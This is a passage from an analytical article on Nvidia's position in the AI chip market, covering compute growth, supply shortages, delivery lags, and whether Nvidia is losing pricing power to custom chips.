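Even so, Google may only be keeping up with the market. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that continued, the industry sold roughly 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Google's 2 million would be 22% of that, the same share as in late 2025. But the same method gives only 14% for the second quarter, so a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend.

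Computing power also grows faster than spending, because each new generation of chips offers more computing for the money. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total installed capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Nvidia cannot expect its revenue to grow that fast just by holding its share.

The labs' contracts should gradually matter more to the whole market. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of the world's computing to grow quickly over the next few years, though it calls its estimates tentative. It argues that after that, this pace could continue only if AI transformed the economy. If the labs become the main buyers, Nvidia's share of the whole market will move closer to its share of their orders.

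### Why deliveries lag behind orders

Installing the chips now takes much less time than preparing a site for them. Kerravala reported that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. Huang said that land, power and an empty building often have to be arranged two or three years ahead.

Nvidia's current sales therefore reflect sites that its customers began planning well before most of the deals in Cembalest's count. Nvidia shipped about $20 billion of Vera Rubin equipment in the October quarter, the product's first, according to Tunguz. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that equals about half a gigawatt. OpenAI's chip with Broadcom should reach about 1.3 gigawatts in all of 2027, and AMD plans roughly 3 gigawatts for all its customers that year.

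The lag affects Nvidia's orders too. About 4.25 of the 12 gigawatts Nvidia expects to supply to OpenAI are for the campus in Ohio, where the first data centers are due in 2028. A delay there would postpone Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia expects to be short of supply until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. In August, customers' forecasts pointed to its revenue doubling in fiscal 2028. Doubling $424 billion would give about $850 billion, which is $110 billion more than Nvidia now expects to sell. During a shortage, customers have a reason to exaggerate their needs, so the real gap may be smaller.

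Which chips reach the labs first depends on what is scarcest.

| Shortage | Who is likely to gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC production and chip packaging | Companies that reserved capacity early, including Nvidia | TSMC makes almost all of the competing chips |
| Memory | Nvidia over AMD | A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, AMD's MI455X 432 |
| Electricity | The chip that does the most work per watt | The owner can't add more chips |
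| Finished buildings | Nvidia | It can send GPUs to a different customer |
| Money | Google and Amazon | Their chips cost less per gigawatt |

Nvidia has prepared heavily for the first two shortages. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If Nvidia earns the margins it forecasts, its production costs in fiscal 2028 will be about $204 billion, so the commitments would cover nearly two years of those costs. Kress said in November that supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Nvidia has also announced plans with six other manufacturers, including Amkor and Ibiden, to expand packaging, testing and the production of circuit boards for chips.

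Nvidia's supply commitments may limit how fast rivals can deliver. Moving an order from Nvidia to AMD does not increase the supply of memory, and the memory in 100 of AMD's new chips would be enough for 150 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. But Google, Amazon and AMD can also sign long supply agreements, and TSMC and the memory makers have good reason not to depend on one customer.

Delays in data-centre construction could help Nvidia in the short run. Nvidia can offer GPUs meant for a delayed site to another cloud company that has power and space, while OpenAI has few other places to put Jalapeño chips.

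Huang told investors in November 2025 that power, financing, memory and chip production were all constraints for a company growing as fast as Nvidia, according to VectorShift. If money becomes harder to raise, the mix of constraints could change again, and cheaper chips would have an advantage they don't have while buyers are taking every chip they can get.

### Is Nvidia losing pricing power?

Nvidia has pricing power if it can raise prices without losing many orders. The argument that it is losing this power starts with the labs' ability to buy other chips. Liang treats Anthropic's mix of chips as a threat to Nvidia's prices. Anthropic can compare the cost of doing the same work on each kind of chip.

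Hyperscalers are in an even stronger position because they buy $60 billion of Nvidia's products in a quarter while designing chips to replace them. Tunguz argues that Nvidia gives hyperscalers more bargaining power when it offers neoclouds less financing. Customers other than hyperscalers fell from 45% to 44% of data center revenue. This is weak evidence that the shift has begun, since those customers still bought 18% more and their share fell only because hyperscalers' purchases grew faster.

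Nvidia may also be giving discounts that do not appear in its prices. Guarantees, investments and longer payment terms all make its chips easier to afford. A guarantee that costs Nvidia nothing unless a customer defaults does not lower its gross margin, even if Nvidia needed it to win the order. Gross margin could therefore stay high for some time after Nvidia's bargaining position weakens.

When an analyst asked about custom chips in August, Huang rejected the idea that they would displace Nvidia. He argued that many of them handle only inference for one cloud or service, whereas Nvidia's systems cover every stage of AI work and run in every cloud. His description of custom chips is fair for Jalapeño but less convincing for TPUs and Trainium, which Anthropic uses for training as well as inference.

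The argument that Nvidia keeps its pricing power rests mainly on the shortage, which makes alternative suppliers much less useful to a lab in negotiations. A lab that refuses Nvidia's price today can't easily replace the chips, because TSMC and the memory makers are also short of capacity for other chip designers. The lab would then have less computing to sell than its competitors.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% in the October quarter to between 71% and 72% in the following one. Kress blamed the cost of memory, which had risen more than Nvidia expected and was heading higher. She expected margins of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, after price increases take effect in that year's first quarter.

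For example, if a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, Nvidia earns a 75% margin. If the cost rises to $28.50 and the price stays the same, the margin falls to 71.5%, the middle of Nvidia's guidance range for the current quarter. If Nvidia then raises the price by the extra $3.50, the margin recovers to 72.5%, the middle of its guidance range for fiscal 2028.

The guidance is therefore consistent with Nvidia passing on higher costs in full without adding its usual profit on top. To return to a 75% margin, it would have to charge $114 in the example. Kress expects memory prices to keep rising, so the actual increases may have to be larger. Changes in product mix could also affect the result. A company that was losing orders over price would struggle to raise its prices at all.

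Nvidia's total gross profit should hold steady. At the middle of Nvidia's guidance, it would be about $93 billion in the January quarter, up from $87 billion in the October quarter, but the January quarter's extra week accounts for the whole increase. Rivals also pay more for memory, so the memory shortage alone does not make Nvidia's chips less competitive.

Orders suggest that demand is still strong. By August, Nvidia had purchase orders for Vera Rubin from every major hyperscaler, AI cloud company and server maker, according to FactSet. Nvidia has also become stricter about financing neoclouds, and Kress promised in November to stay "disciplined & selective", but this is less clear evidence of strong demand. A supplier worried about finding buyers would be more likely to loosen its terms, but lenders' doubts about neoclouds may have forced Nvidia to be careful.

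Rental prices are harder to judge because most large contracts are private. Kress said customers were fully using Nvidia's chips in every cloud it supplies, but she gave no prices. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX work out to about $26 billion a year per gigawatt if SpaceX has no more GPUs than it has reported. For a GB200 chip, that is about $54,000 a year, or $6.20 an hour, more than three times SemiAnalysis's estimate of the cost to own and run one.

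At that rent, a cloud company would collect more in a single year than Nvidia charges for the chip, before paying for buildings and power. It could afford to pay a few per cent more for the chip. But Anthropic signed those contracts when it urgently needed capacity, so other customers probably pay less rent.

Nvidia will face more pressure to lower its prices starting in 2028, when its supply may catch up with demand. By then OpenAI and Anthropic should have far more custom chips and more software that runs well on several platforms. They could then delay an order until Nvidia lowered its price, which they can't do while computing is scarce.
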